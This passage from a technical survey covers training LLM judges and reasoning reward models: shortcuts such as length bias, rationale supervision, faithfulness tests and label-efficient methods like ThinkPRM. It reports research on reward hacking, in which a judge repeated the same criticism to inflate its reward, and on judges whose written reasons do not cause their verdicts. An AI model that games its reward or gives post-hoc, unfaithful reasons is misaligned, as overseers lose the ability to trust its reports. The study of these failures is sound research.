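Training makes judgements with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If five of the seven verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each correct judgement gets an advantage of +0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. On a harder pair with only one correct verdict, that judgement gets +2.45 and the others −0.41. If all seven verdicts are the same, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises divergence from a reference model, as in ordinary training from human feedback.

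Every word in a judgement gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the verdict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the main problem in training models to reason, because many words share a single reward given at the end. The problem is probably worse for judges than for models that solve mathematics problems. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and every lucky guess reinforces the reasoning before it.

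The reward also shares a weakness with the Bradley–Terry loss in that it doesn't depend on why the verdict was right. In the length-and-content data, a judge whose reasoning always favours the longer answer is right 95% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.90. A judge that reasons only about content and assesses it correctly 80% of the time earns 0.60, so reinforcement learning would favour the first. Reasoning about content alone earns a higher reward only if the judge gets content right in more than 95% of pairs. Supporters of supervised rationales want to correct this weakness by rewarding good reasons as well.

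Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning still discourages shortcuts more strongly than distillation does. In their proof, a shortcut gives the wrong verdict in a fraction ε of the distillation examples and in a larger fraction δ of the cases that arise in reinforcement learning. Dropping the shortcut then improves the distillation objective by ε and the reinforcement learning objective by δ. If ε is 1% and δ is 5%, the incentive to drop the shortcut is five times as strong in reinforcement learning.

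The conclusion depends on δ being larger than ε. Chen and colleagues argue that it is because distillation data contain mostly good examples, while reinforcement learning also explores bad ones. But a judge in training only explores new judgements of the answer pairs it is given. RM-R1's pairs came from the same collection in both stages, so a preference for long answers would presumably pick the wrong answer about equally often in each.

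Chen and colleagues removed at least one shortcut from RM-R1's training data by hand. In about 30% of Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs, every rejected answer contained a formatting marker that the preferred answers lacked. A reward model could have ranked these pairs using the marker alone. Chen and colleagues left these pairs out, so part of any advantage RM-R1 showed over a scalar model trained on the full collection would come from cleaner data rather than from reasoning.

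### Voting over several judgements

A reasoning judge can give different verdicts on the same pair because it generates text partly at random. Developers use this variation by sampling several judgements and taking the majority verdict. Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Reasoning Model* on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and science. With five votes, their 7-billion-parameter judge's score rose from 70.3% to 72.4%.

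If the judge's mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every pair, five votes would have raised its accuracy to about 84%. Most of the mistakes must therefore recur from one sample to the next. Voting helps with occasional slips, but a judge that tends to favour long answers will usually do so in most of its samples.

Liu, Wang and colleagues developed DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that gives each answer a score from 1 to 10 and adds up the scores over several samples. Eight samples raised its average over several benchmarks from 67.9 to 70.6, and 32 raised it to 71.0. The team also trained a scalar model to estimate which judgements were sound and counted only the half it rated higher, which raised the average with 32 samples to 72.8.

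### Three reasoning judges of 2025

RM-R1's main addition is its structured procedure. Chen and colleagues tested the parts on RewardBench, starting from a 32-billion-parameter language model that scored 85.8 without any training as a judge:

| Version | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| No training | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.5 |
| With written criteria | 90.1 |
| With tasks sorted into reasoning and chat | 90.8 |
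| With distillation first (RM-R1) | 91.4 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and the other three changes together added 1.9 points. In a separate test, a 14-billion-parameter judge did better as the team raised the limit on its judgements from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

Guo and colleagues trained their judges by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's judgements, on a mixture drawn from about 420,000 pairs. They made many of these pairs by checking answers to questions with known solutions. Their starting models had already learned general reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the work doesn't show that a judge can do without distillation altogether. A judge of this kind compares only two answers at a time, so Guo and colleagues ranked larger sets through tournaments. Choosing the best of eight answers takes seven comparisons in a knockout and 28 if every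 answer is compared with every other.

DeepSeek-GRM can score any number of answers at once. Before scoring them, it writes principles for the question, much like RM-R1's criteria. Without the principles, its average fell from 69.9 to 67.5. Both figures come from one judgement per question, written by choosing the most probable word at each step. With the principles, one randomly sampled judgement per question averaged 67.9.

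Writing principles doesn't automatically help a judge. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o scored 76.1% on RewardBench's harder chat questions without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. It reached 77.8% when Liu, Wang and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct scores. That filter used the right answers, so the 77.8% shows how much good principles could help but doesn't predict how a judge would do on new questions.

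### Style and correctness in RM-Bench

A judge can score a high average without having become less superficial, because the answer whose style it prefers is often also the correct one. *RM-Bench* (2024) separates style from correctness. Each test has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the three hard ones.

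A model that judged purely by style would get every easy pair right, half of the normal ones and none of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. In the benchmark's original tests of nearly 40 reward models, even the best struggled to beat guessing when style favoured the wrong answer.

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used RM-Bench to argue for a judge that reads the answers twice. In the first pass, it picks up to three criteria that matter most for the question and notes possible faults. In the second, it re-examines the answers using those notes. Jiao and colleagues think other judges use too many criteria and check none of them properly.

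Their 14-billion-parameter judge scored 92.1 on RewardBench, below the 95.1 of INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters. On RM-Bench the order was reversed:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, scalar, 70B | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| Two-pass reasoning judge, 14B | 92.0 | 88.1 | 77.6 | 85.9 |

The models scored the same on the easy pairs, and the reasoning judge scored almost 33 points higher on the hard ones. But it also scored 12 points higher on the normal pairs, where style cannot decide the verdict, so it must be better at judging content. That alone would help it on the hard pairs, even if it gave style as much weight as the other model did.

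The results by subject fit this explanation. The reasoning judge led by 27 points in mathematics and 23 in code, where a judge can work out the answer itself. It led by 11 points in chat and trailed by one point in safety.

### How much of the difference is due to reasoning?

Pan and colleagues warn that a higher benchmark score may come from peculiarities of the training pipeline rather than better reasoning. The two models in *Think Twice* differ in almost every respect. INF-ORM builds on Llama 3.1, while the reasoning judge builds on Qwen3-14B, a newer language model that can already reason at length. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B as a judge without training it further. On three benchmarks, it came within 0.6 points of Guo and colleagues' trained 32-billion-parameter judge. Much of the apparent effect of a training method may therefore come from the choice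 of language model.

The training data matter too. When Jiao and colleagues removed HelpSteer3 from the training mix, their judge's average over three benchmarks fell by 2.1 points. Removing the second pass lowered it by 2.5 points. The reasoning judge also uses much more compute, taking 15.9 seconds per comparison on two H100 chips, while INF-ORM takes 0.25 seconds.

The comparison also omits the strongest scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which came out three months earlier and which Jiao and colleagues cite but leave out of their tables. Without writing any reasons, that model beat the two-pass judge by about seven points on RM-Bench overall and nine on the hard pairs, so a scalar model can do well on the hard pairs. But it needed 26 million preference pairs, so reasoning may still reduce the number of labels a developer needs.

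Most of the ablations in *Think Twice* compare one form of reasoning with another. Merging the two passes into one lowered the average score from 84.2 to 83.3, and adding a third or fourth pass also made the judge worse. The most informative test removed the penalty for ignoring the required format. The judge then learned to skip much of the reasoning and write little more than a verdict, yet its average fell by only 0.9 points. It may not have done this on every pair, so the result only weakly suggests that the written analysis contributes less than the headline comparison implies.

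The other three teams ran closer controls. Each trained a judge without reasoning on the same language model and the same or closely matched preference data:

| Reasoning judge | Control | Test | Control's score | Reasoning judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B | Verdict-only | Average of three benchmarks | 77.4 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1, 32B, distillation stage only | Verdict-only | Average of three benchmarks | 76.6 | 79.2 |
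| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | Verdict-only | RewardBench | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 7B | Verdict-only | RewardBench | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, no random sampling | Scalar | Average over four test sets | 68.6 | 69.9 |

With these controls, the advantage of reasoning shrinks to between 0.8 and 3.8 points. The full RM-R1 also differs from its control because it used reinforcement learning rather than ordinary supervised training. Without that difference, the gain is 2.6 points (second row).

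Part of that gain could still come from the teachers, Claude and o3, since the verdict-only model never saw their judgements. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on the teachers' judgements and then on verdicts alone, so that it stopped writing reasons. It averaged 77.8, barely above the verdict-only model's 77.4. This suggests that the benefit comes from reasoning while judging rather than from knowledge absorbed from the teachers, although the later training may have erased some of that knowledge.

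The gains from reasoning were uneven. Guo and colleagues found that it raised their 32-billion-parameter judge's score on RewardBench's mathematics and code questions from 90.9% to 98.3%. But on questions with checkable answers, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that their reasoning judge, DeepSeek-GRM, scored 59.8%, while their scalar control scored 66.7%. The results probably differ because solving the problem first helps only if the judge can solve it. Guo and colleagues started from models trained to solve problems step by step, while DeepSeek-GRM started from Gemma-2, an older general-purpose model.

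None of these controls shows directly that reasoning makes a judge rely less on style. RM-R1 beat its verdict-only control by 3.7 points on RM-Bench, but that figure averages the easy, normal and hard pairs. The closest test is RewardBench's category of harder chat questions, which includes pairs designed so that the worse answer looks better. In that category, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judge from 85.1% to 81.1% and raised that of their 7-billion-parameter judge by less than a point.

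## The view that the reasons themselves must be supervised

A judge that compares two answers can easily be right by luck. Suppose it finds the real difference in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest. It will be right in 80% of pairs, and a quarter of those correct verdicts will be luck. If it follows a shortcut instead of guessing, even more of its unsupported verdicts will be right. Some researchers therefore want training to reward good reasons as well as correct verdicts.

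Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models are right for the wrong reasons. On mathematics problems, models rarely reached the right answer through faulty working, because few wrong methods produce it. On HelpSteer3, the dataset with written human feedback, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with criticism that did not match the annotators' objections. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small RM-R1 model. Wrong verdicts almost always came with wrong criticism.

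### Matching a judge's reasons to human ones

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned this kind of check into a score called rationale consistency. The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, calculates it in four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments on a pair into separate reasons, each specific enough to check. It drops duplicates, general praise and points on which the annotators contradict each other.
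2. The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model compares the two lists and scores each possible match from 0 to 1. A vague reason that does not locate the problem gets 0.
4. A program picks the one-to-one matching with the highest total, so a broad reason such as "B follows the instructions better" cannot count several times.

If pair k has n_k human reasons and its best matching has a total score of S_k, then over N pairs

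rationale consistency = (1/N) Σ S_k / n_k.

In one of their examples, a user asked for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit 100". The annotators preferred answer B and gave four reasons. Answer A never named the product, used hashtags and went over 100 characters, while B left out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, so both would have received full marks on a test of verdicts alone. The reasons o3-mini gave included B's emoji, its clear label for each option and its statement that its ads were under 100 characters. None of these matched a human reason, so the model scored 0 out of 4. The larger model, o3, identified the missing name, the broken limit and B's own omission, and scored 3 out of 4.

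Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct verdict reached for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model behaves well during training to hide different goals. Their experiments do not test for hidden intent, and o3-mini's answer gives no sign of it.

They tested 19 leading models from 2025 on 1,000 pairs. Even the best matched only about 40% of the human reasons. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro matched clearly more of them than models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, although the two groups' verdicts were about equally accurate. The widest gap was between o3 and o3-mini, whose rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

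### Rewarding reasons along with verdicts

To train a judge, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply two scores:

reward = verdict score × rationale score.

The verdict score is 1 or 0. The rationale score is average precision, which depends on how many human reasons the judge finds and how early it lists them. Each matched reason contributes the fraction of the judge's list, up to and including that reason, that matches human reasons. The score is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of human reasons. If a judge's first three reasons match three of four human ones, it scores (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If the same three reasons come third, fourth and fifth, it scores (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36.

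In the length-and-content example, a judge that always favoured the longer answer earned more under a verdict-only reward than one that judged content correctly 80% of the time. Under the new reward, if the annotators' reasons concern content, a judge that cites length earns almost nothing, while one that judges content and has an average rationale score of 0.4 on its correct verdicts earns 0.32. The new reward also makes easy pairs useful for training with GRPO, because judgements that all reach the right verdict can earn different rewards.

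They trained two judges on HelpSteer3 with each reward and kept the rest of the training the same. JudgeBench consists of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14B judge | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| RM-Bench, 30B judge | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench, 14B judge | 70.0 | 79.1 |
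| JudgeBench, 30B judge | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 16.8 | 25.3 |

Training that rewarded only verdicts made the reasons worse. It lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% on HelpSteer3 and 23.9% on creative writing, and it raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell to 0.05%.

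Both kinds of judge were about equally accurate during training. They differed only on other benchmarks, as one would expect if the verdict-only judge had learned shortcuts that worked on HelpSteer3. The 87.1% on RM-Bench was the best result in the team's comparison, but the team left out Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar model trained on 26 million pairs, which scored 92.8%.

*R-Align*, by Lai and colleagues, uses a stricter reward. A judge receives 1 if its verdict is right and its reasons include the decisive ones from a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. A judge that correctly prefers the kinder reply, but only because that reply uses bullet points, would receive 0.

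They report how often a correct verdict comes with the wrong reasons, which they call spurious correctness. The table shows results for their 14-billion-parameter judge, in per cent:

| Test | Measure | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Accuracy | 74.1 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | Accuracy | 87.9 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
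| RewardBench 2 | Spurious correctness | 20.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
| PPE (Chatbot Arena votes) | Accuracy | 65.2 | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| PPE (Chatbot Arena votes) | Spurious correctness | 36.9 | 45.7 | 26.9 |

The reasons improved much more than the verdicts. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, rewarding reasons cut spurious correctness by 4 to 13 points compared with rewarding verdicts alone, but verdict accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on all three tests. Verdict-only training did little harm to the smaller judge's reasons, so the decline both teams describe does not happen in every model.

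Lai and colleagues also have evidence on whether reasoning is enough. Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 20.5% for GPT-5's chat version and 11.7% for its reasoning version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model also had lower rates with reasoning, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with reasoning (29.5%) than without it (24.9%). Two trained reasoning judges with 32 billion parameters did far worse than any of the larger models, at 59.0% for the Reward Reasoning Model and 50.7% for one version of RM-R1. Another version of RM-R1, the same size but built on a different language model, had a rate of 32.9%.

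### Pairs that come without human reasons

Most preference datasets contain only labels, but Wang, Wang and colleagues had human comments for about 36,000 of their 164,000 training pairs. On those pairs, a correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main criticisms sufficiently resemble the annotators'. This reward is more lenient than the other two because a correct verdict with poor reasons still earns 1.

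For the remaining pairs, they train a second model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus from the judge's criticism. They keep updating MetaRM as the judge changes, because a fixed version becomes less accurate as the judge's criticism diverges from the training data. In a test on HelpSteer3 in which half the pairs kept their comments, this worked about as well as having comments for every pair. Giving the bonus only where comments existed, with no prediction for the rest, was worse than ignoring reasons. The team attributes this to conflict between the two kinds of reward.

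Rewarding the reasons improved the 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven benchmarks, raising its average score from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the higher average as 64.8%, which does not match its individual scores.) The judge rewarded for its reasons was also more likely to write "incorrect" or "unrelated" than the verdict-only judge, and used words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "detailed" less often.

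Lai and colleagues instead have Gemini 3 Pro write the missing explanations. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, do without reference explanations, because a judge's reason can be valid without matching a reference, or resemble one and still rest on a false claim. Their method, DeCert, uses language models to rate a judgement in three respects:

- **Soundness:** whether the evidence supports each claim and each conclusion follows from the claims before it.
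- **Coverage:** whether the judgement deals with the important differences, which another model has listed without seeing the judgement.
- **Decision support:** whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

Decision support counts any criterion the judge leaves out fully against the response the judge preferred. For general questions, correctness and instruction-following each have a weight of 0.30, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. Suppose the judge shows that A is fully better on correctness and clarity but does not discuss the other two criteria. The worst case for A is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the reasons do not establish that A is better. If the judge also shows that A is fully better on instruction-following, the worst case rises to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, which is enough to establish that A is better.

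Sun and colleagues sample eight judgements for each pair of responses. When all eight verdicts are right, they train the judge to prefer the best-supported judgement to the worst. Their Qwen3-8B judge scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, while one trained on the same data using only verdict correctness scored 73.5%. Adding pairs of judgements in which both verdicts were right also raised a judge's agreement with human reasons from 0.22 to 0.26 on a measure similar to average precision, although the training used no human reasons.

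They also tested the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge, which scored 72.8% on RM-Bench, slightly below their own verdict-only judge. The two had different training data, so this is only weak evidence against R-Align, but it is consistent with the small accuracy gains that Lai and colleagues found at that size.

### How reliable are the reference reasons?

Human comments leave things out. In one of Wang, Liu and colleagues' examples, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. GPT-5 matched all three human reasons for preferring one of the answers, and added that the other answer had switched to Geoffrey Howe when the user probably meant Douglas Hurd. One annotator had noticed the wrong first name, but the program that splits up comments discarded the remark as irrelevant.

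The extra point can lower the training reward, though not rationale consistency, which counts only the human reasons found. If a judge lists a valid reason that the annotators missed and then matches all three of theirs, its rationale score is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.64 instead of 1. Training would therefore discourage it from listing valid reasons that the annotators missed.

The reasons can also depend on how the annotators read the request. In the advertising example, the user did not say whether "count limit 100" meant characters or words. Most of A's slogans exceed 100 characters only because of their hashtags, so two of the four human reasons largely concern the same feature. For creative writing, three annotators judged each of 350 pairs, and Wang, Liu and colleagues discarded 143 because the annotators disagreed. This disagreement may partly explain why rewarding reasons raised rationale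 consistency there only from 23.9% before training to 25.3%.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several valid arguments can lead to the same verdict, but say this rarely matters in practice because strong models usually agree with the reference explanations. The reasoning version of GPT-5 missed the decisive reason in only 11.7% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. The rates on the other two tests were 3.4% and 6.9%, but Gemini 3 Pro wrote those references from the label alone, so some of the agreement may reflect what language models have in common rather than what people had in mind.

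People may also decide first and find reasons afterwards. Wang, Liu and colleagues respond, citing earlier work on annotation, that asking annotators for reasons makes them compare the answers more carefully. That is a reason to trust the labels, but it does not show that the annotators chose them for the reasons they wrote down.

For the label-only datasets, Lai and colleagues told Gemini which answer had won and instructed it to argue for that answer. If it found no important difference, it was to explain how "minor factors (tone, brevity, formatting)" justified the label. They generated explanations for most of their training data this way. Where annotators had preferred an answer for its formatting, the explanation may therefore teach the judge to cite formatting, which is the shortcut the method is supposed to remove.

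### Can the checker make mistakes?

All these methods depend on a language model to assess the judge's reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced their matching model with DeepSeek-R1 and got almost identical scores (R² = 0.983). Model rankings were also similar (a rank correlation of 0.85) on the creative writing pairs, which different annotators had judged. The scores are evidently stable, but two matching models can make the same mistakes. Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's decisions against human ones and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90), though on only 53 cases.

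Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a checker needs human comments. On 49 hand-labelled judgements, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when asked directly whether the criticism was correct, and 92% when it compared the criticism's main points with the annotators'. The same change raised accuracy from 49% to 86% for GPT-5-mini, the cheaper model they used in training. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that human comments supply information these checkers could not infer on their own.

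A judge can also learn to exploit the checker. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge for the share of human criticisms it found, it listed far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse. They switched to F1, which also penalises unmatched criticisms. After longer training, the judge began repeating the same criticism, which raised the reward for its reasons while its verdicts got worse, so they told the checker to look for repetition. This is reward hacking with the judge as the policy, and they found each exploit only after it appeared.

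### Do the stated reasons cause the verdict?

Even if a judge's reasons matched human reasons perfectly, it might not have used them to reach its verdict. It might choose the longer answer before writing anything and then look for faults in the other one. In the length-and-content example, such a judge would be right in 95% of pairs. If its reasons scored 0.4 whenever its verdict was right, its average reward would be 0.38, compared with 0.32 for the judge that decides by content. Finding the faults that people found is difficult, and a judge that has found them may well use them, but the reward does not require it to.

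Wang, Liu and colleagues recognise that models can justify a biased decision afterwards, and they describe their method as making the reasons lead to the verdict. However, their formula only measures whether the reasons match and whether the verdict is right. When they rewarded only the reasons in one experiment, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted them. They therefore kept the verdict in the reward, but multiplying the two scores does not prove that the verdict depends on the reasons.

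In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether a judge's explanations depend on irrelevant information. The judge compared two summaries of a document, one from a language model and one from an older program that copies out sentences. The summaries stayed the same, but the labels naming their sources were absent, correct, swapped or replaced by a meaningless badge. In a final condition, the judge saw swapped labels before learning the correct ones. The judge's choices and explanations shifted with the labels. To separate the two effects, Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much the explanation changed when the verdict did not. An explanation that changes with a false label cannot be based on the texts alone. The effect was considerably smaller when the judge had to write notes with quotations and could not edit them before scoring the summaries.

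Sun and colleagues instead changed an important point in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs, and checked whether the judge's reasons changed to match. After DeCert training, a Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. It repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1% of cases, down from 34.0%. This shows that the reasons follow the content of the answers, but not that the verdict follows the reasons. Sun and colleagues say that their tests do not establish whether the reasons reflect how the model decides.

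A judge's internal state can also contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better. The verdicts were right only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier, trained on human labels and given the judges' internal activations, was right 84.6% of the time. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, so the classifier may have relied partly on length. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels.

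Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a judge's internal state contains some information, that changing the state changes the verdict, and that the judge used that information to decide. They established the first, and established the second by editing the activations of 41 judges while they were running. They say that they did not establish the third.

Written reasons raise the same problem. Rationale consistency addresses only the first claim, since it measures what the text contains. The second claim could be tested directly by keeping the answers fixed, replacing a sound reason in the judge's text with a false one, and checking whether the verdict changes. The verdict might not always change, since the scores of CLoud, the critique-writing design from 2024, hardly changed when its critiques did.

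Supervising reasons could improve verdicts even if the verdicts don't depend on the stated reasons. The same network produces both, so training it to notice a missing product name may improve its internal representation of an answer. That would explain how Wang, Liu and colleagues' judges gained six to nine points on JudgeBench. If so, a developer could not rely on a judge's stated reasons to tell whether it was still using a shortcut.

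## Does reasoning reduce the need for labels in text and mathematics?

Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that a preference label records only which of two answers was preferred, so a scalar model has to average over many similar pairs to learn why. A model that reasons can check an answer against its existing knowledge, so it might need far fewer pairs.

Several teams report that reward models need much less data when they reason. RationalRewards, a reward model for images, reportedly needs 10 to 20 times less, and claims for text and mathematics range from three times to several hundred thousand times less. These figures could mean that reasoning replaces labels, or that it brings in knowledge that someone else already did the work to produce.

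### ThinkPRM

Labelling data for process reward models is especially laborious, because somebody has to judge every step. PRM800K, a widely used dataset, has about 800,000 human step labels but covers only 12,000 mathematics problems. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to use as few of these labels as possible. Their model, ThinkPRM, writes out a check of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and then outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the whole solution is correct. Its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

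They made the training data in three stages:

1. They took problems and solutions from PRM800K and had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, check each solution step by step.
2. They threw out every check that lacked a clear verdict on some step, ran past 4,096 tokens, or disagreed with the human label on even one step.
3. They stopped once they had 1,000 checks, about half of them on correct solutions.

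These checks contain about 8,100 step verdicts, so the "1,000 synthetic examples" and "8,000 process labels" in accounts of ThinkPRM are the same training set, counted by check and by step. The verdicts equal about 1% of the 712,000 labels in PRM800K's training portion. The number of labels used is somewhat higher, because rejecting a bad check also takes human labels.

For comparison, Khalifa and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter language model as a discriminative process reward model, which scores steps without writing anything. Even with all 712,000 labels, it scored up to 8 F1 points below ThinkPRM on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. They also trained it on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 solutions, which provides a baseline with as few examples as ThinkPRM had. As examples were added, ThinkPRM improved much faster than the discriminative model.

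ThinkPRM's language model could already check mathematics before this training. The table gives F1 scores on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench:

| Version of the 14B model | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 39.1 | 32.7 |
| Untrained, asked for a yes or no | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| Untrained, asked for the first wrong step | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| ThinkPRM | 87.3 | 85.7 |

Changing the instructions closed about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and ThinkPRM, without any labels. Some of the remaining improvement came from producing fewer unusable outputs. The untrained model looped, rambled or broke the format in 13% to 19% of cases, compared with about 2% for ThinkPRM. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved its score from about 5 to about 76, but more than half of its outputs before training had been unusable. Half an hour of training on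 1,000 examples is unlikely to teach a model to check Olympiad solutions, so most of the ability must have been there already.

The discriminative model started from the same language model, though, so it had the same knowledge, and writing out the checks apparently let ThinkPRM use more of it. Unlike the discriminative model, ThinkPRM also had help from QwQ, but a stronger teacher isn't essential. When Khalifa and colleagues trained QwQ on its own filtered checks, its scores rose from 50.6 and 55.5 to about 73 on both tests.

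The human labels were still useful for filtering the training data. In a larger experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept 128,000 checks whose final verdict was right, regardless of their judgments on individual steps. A model trained on these did clearly worse than one trained on 65,000 checks that matched the human labels at every step.

ThinkPRM was also tested outside mathematics, where it had to select from several candidate answers. It beat the discriminative model trained on the full dataset by 8 percentage points on physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions, and by 4.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The tests had only 86 questions and 200 problems, so the leads come to about seven questions and nine problems. The trend in physics is stronger evidence than the size of the lead. The discriminative model's choices got substantially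 worse when it had 32 candidates to choose from, as one would expect if it sometimes overrated bad answers. Training ThinkPRM on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000 improved its results in mathematics but lowered them in other subjects.

### Critiques and rationales in 2024

Two earlier teams tried adding explanations to ordinary preference pairs. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) kept the scalar reward model but had it score each answer together with a short critique of that answer. A language model wrote the critiques without being shown which answer people had preferred.

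They report that one pair with good critiques is worth 40 ordinary pairs. With critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest critic they tried, 5,000 pairs gave a better reward model than 200,000 pairs without critiques. With critiques by Command R+, a weaker model, 5,000 pairs were worth about 90,000, or 18 each. With two weaker critics, each pair was worth about 12. Critiques by the weakest, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, made a reward model of the same size worse on most tests. Stronger critics saved more labels, which suggests that the critiques carried the critic's knowledge.

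The saving also shrank as the number of labels grew. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 to 200,000 pairs, with and without critiques by Command R+. With 200,000 pairs, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. Critiques did little to improve a reward model built on Command R, which had already learned from a large amount of preference data. Critiques by Command R+ lowered that model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 90% to 73%.

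Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues argue that critiques do more than pass on the critic's knowledge. When they asked one critic, Command R+, to score the answers itself, it did far worse on reasoning questions than the reward models that read critiques. But they had it rate each answer separately from 0 to 10 and counted a pair as correct only if the better answer got the higher rating. It was right on 7% of the reasoning pairs, where a coin toss would get 50%, so most pairs were presumably tied, which makes the score a poor measure of what Command R+ knew.

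Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, needed no stronger model. They told Mistral-7B which answer in each pair had won, had it explain why, and then trained the same model on the pairs and explanations together. They used DPO, so the result was a policy. If Δ is the difference in implicit reward between the two answers and r is the rationale, the loss for a pair is

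−ln σ(Δ) − γ ln π(r | x, y_w preferred to y_l),

where γ sets how much the rationale counts. The first term is ordinary DPO, and the second rewards the model for being able to explain the preference.

On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO needed 9,000 pairs to produce a policy that beat the starting model about 60% of the time, with GPT-4o as the judge. With rationales, 3,000 pairs were enough, and more pairs raised the win rate above 66%. The model could have worked out everything in the rationales from the pair, the label and its own knowledge, so this is good evidence that explanations can help a model learn more from the same labels.

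It is less clear what the policy learned. The policy trained with ordinary DPO gave answers more than five times as long as those of the policy trained with rationales. General rationales, which praised qualities such as clarity and conciseness, also worked faster than detailed rationales about the particular answers. Some of the threefold saving may therefore come from learning a popular style sooner. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rationales added only 0.8 points with Orca and 1.6 with UltraFeedback.

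Just and colleagues showed that the content of the rationales matters. A policy trained on rationales shuffled between pairs lost 99% of its comparisons with one trained on the original rationales, and a policy trained on reversed rationales lost 87%.

Their theoretical argument is weaker. For a model trained on n pairs without rationales, they bound the gap between training and test error by

√(2σ²(I_Z + I_S)/n),

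where σ describes the spread of the loss, I_Z is the information the model stores about the labels, and I_S is what it stores about the particular prompts and answers. With rationales, a small constant takes the place of I_S, so fewer pairs give the same bound. But the proof assumes that a model with rationales learns little else from the answers, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It also covers a model that reads the rationale before predicting the label, while their trained policy answers users without one.

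### Rubrics from seventy pairs

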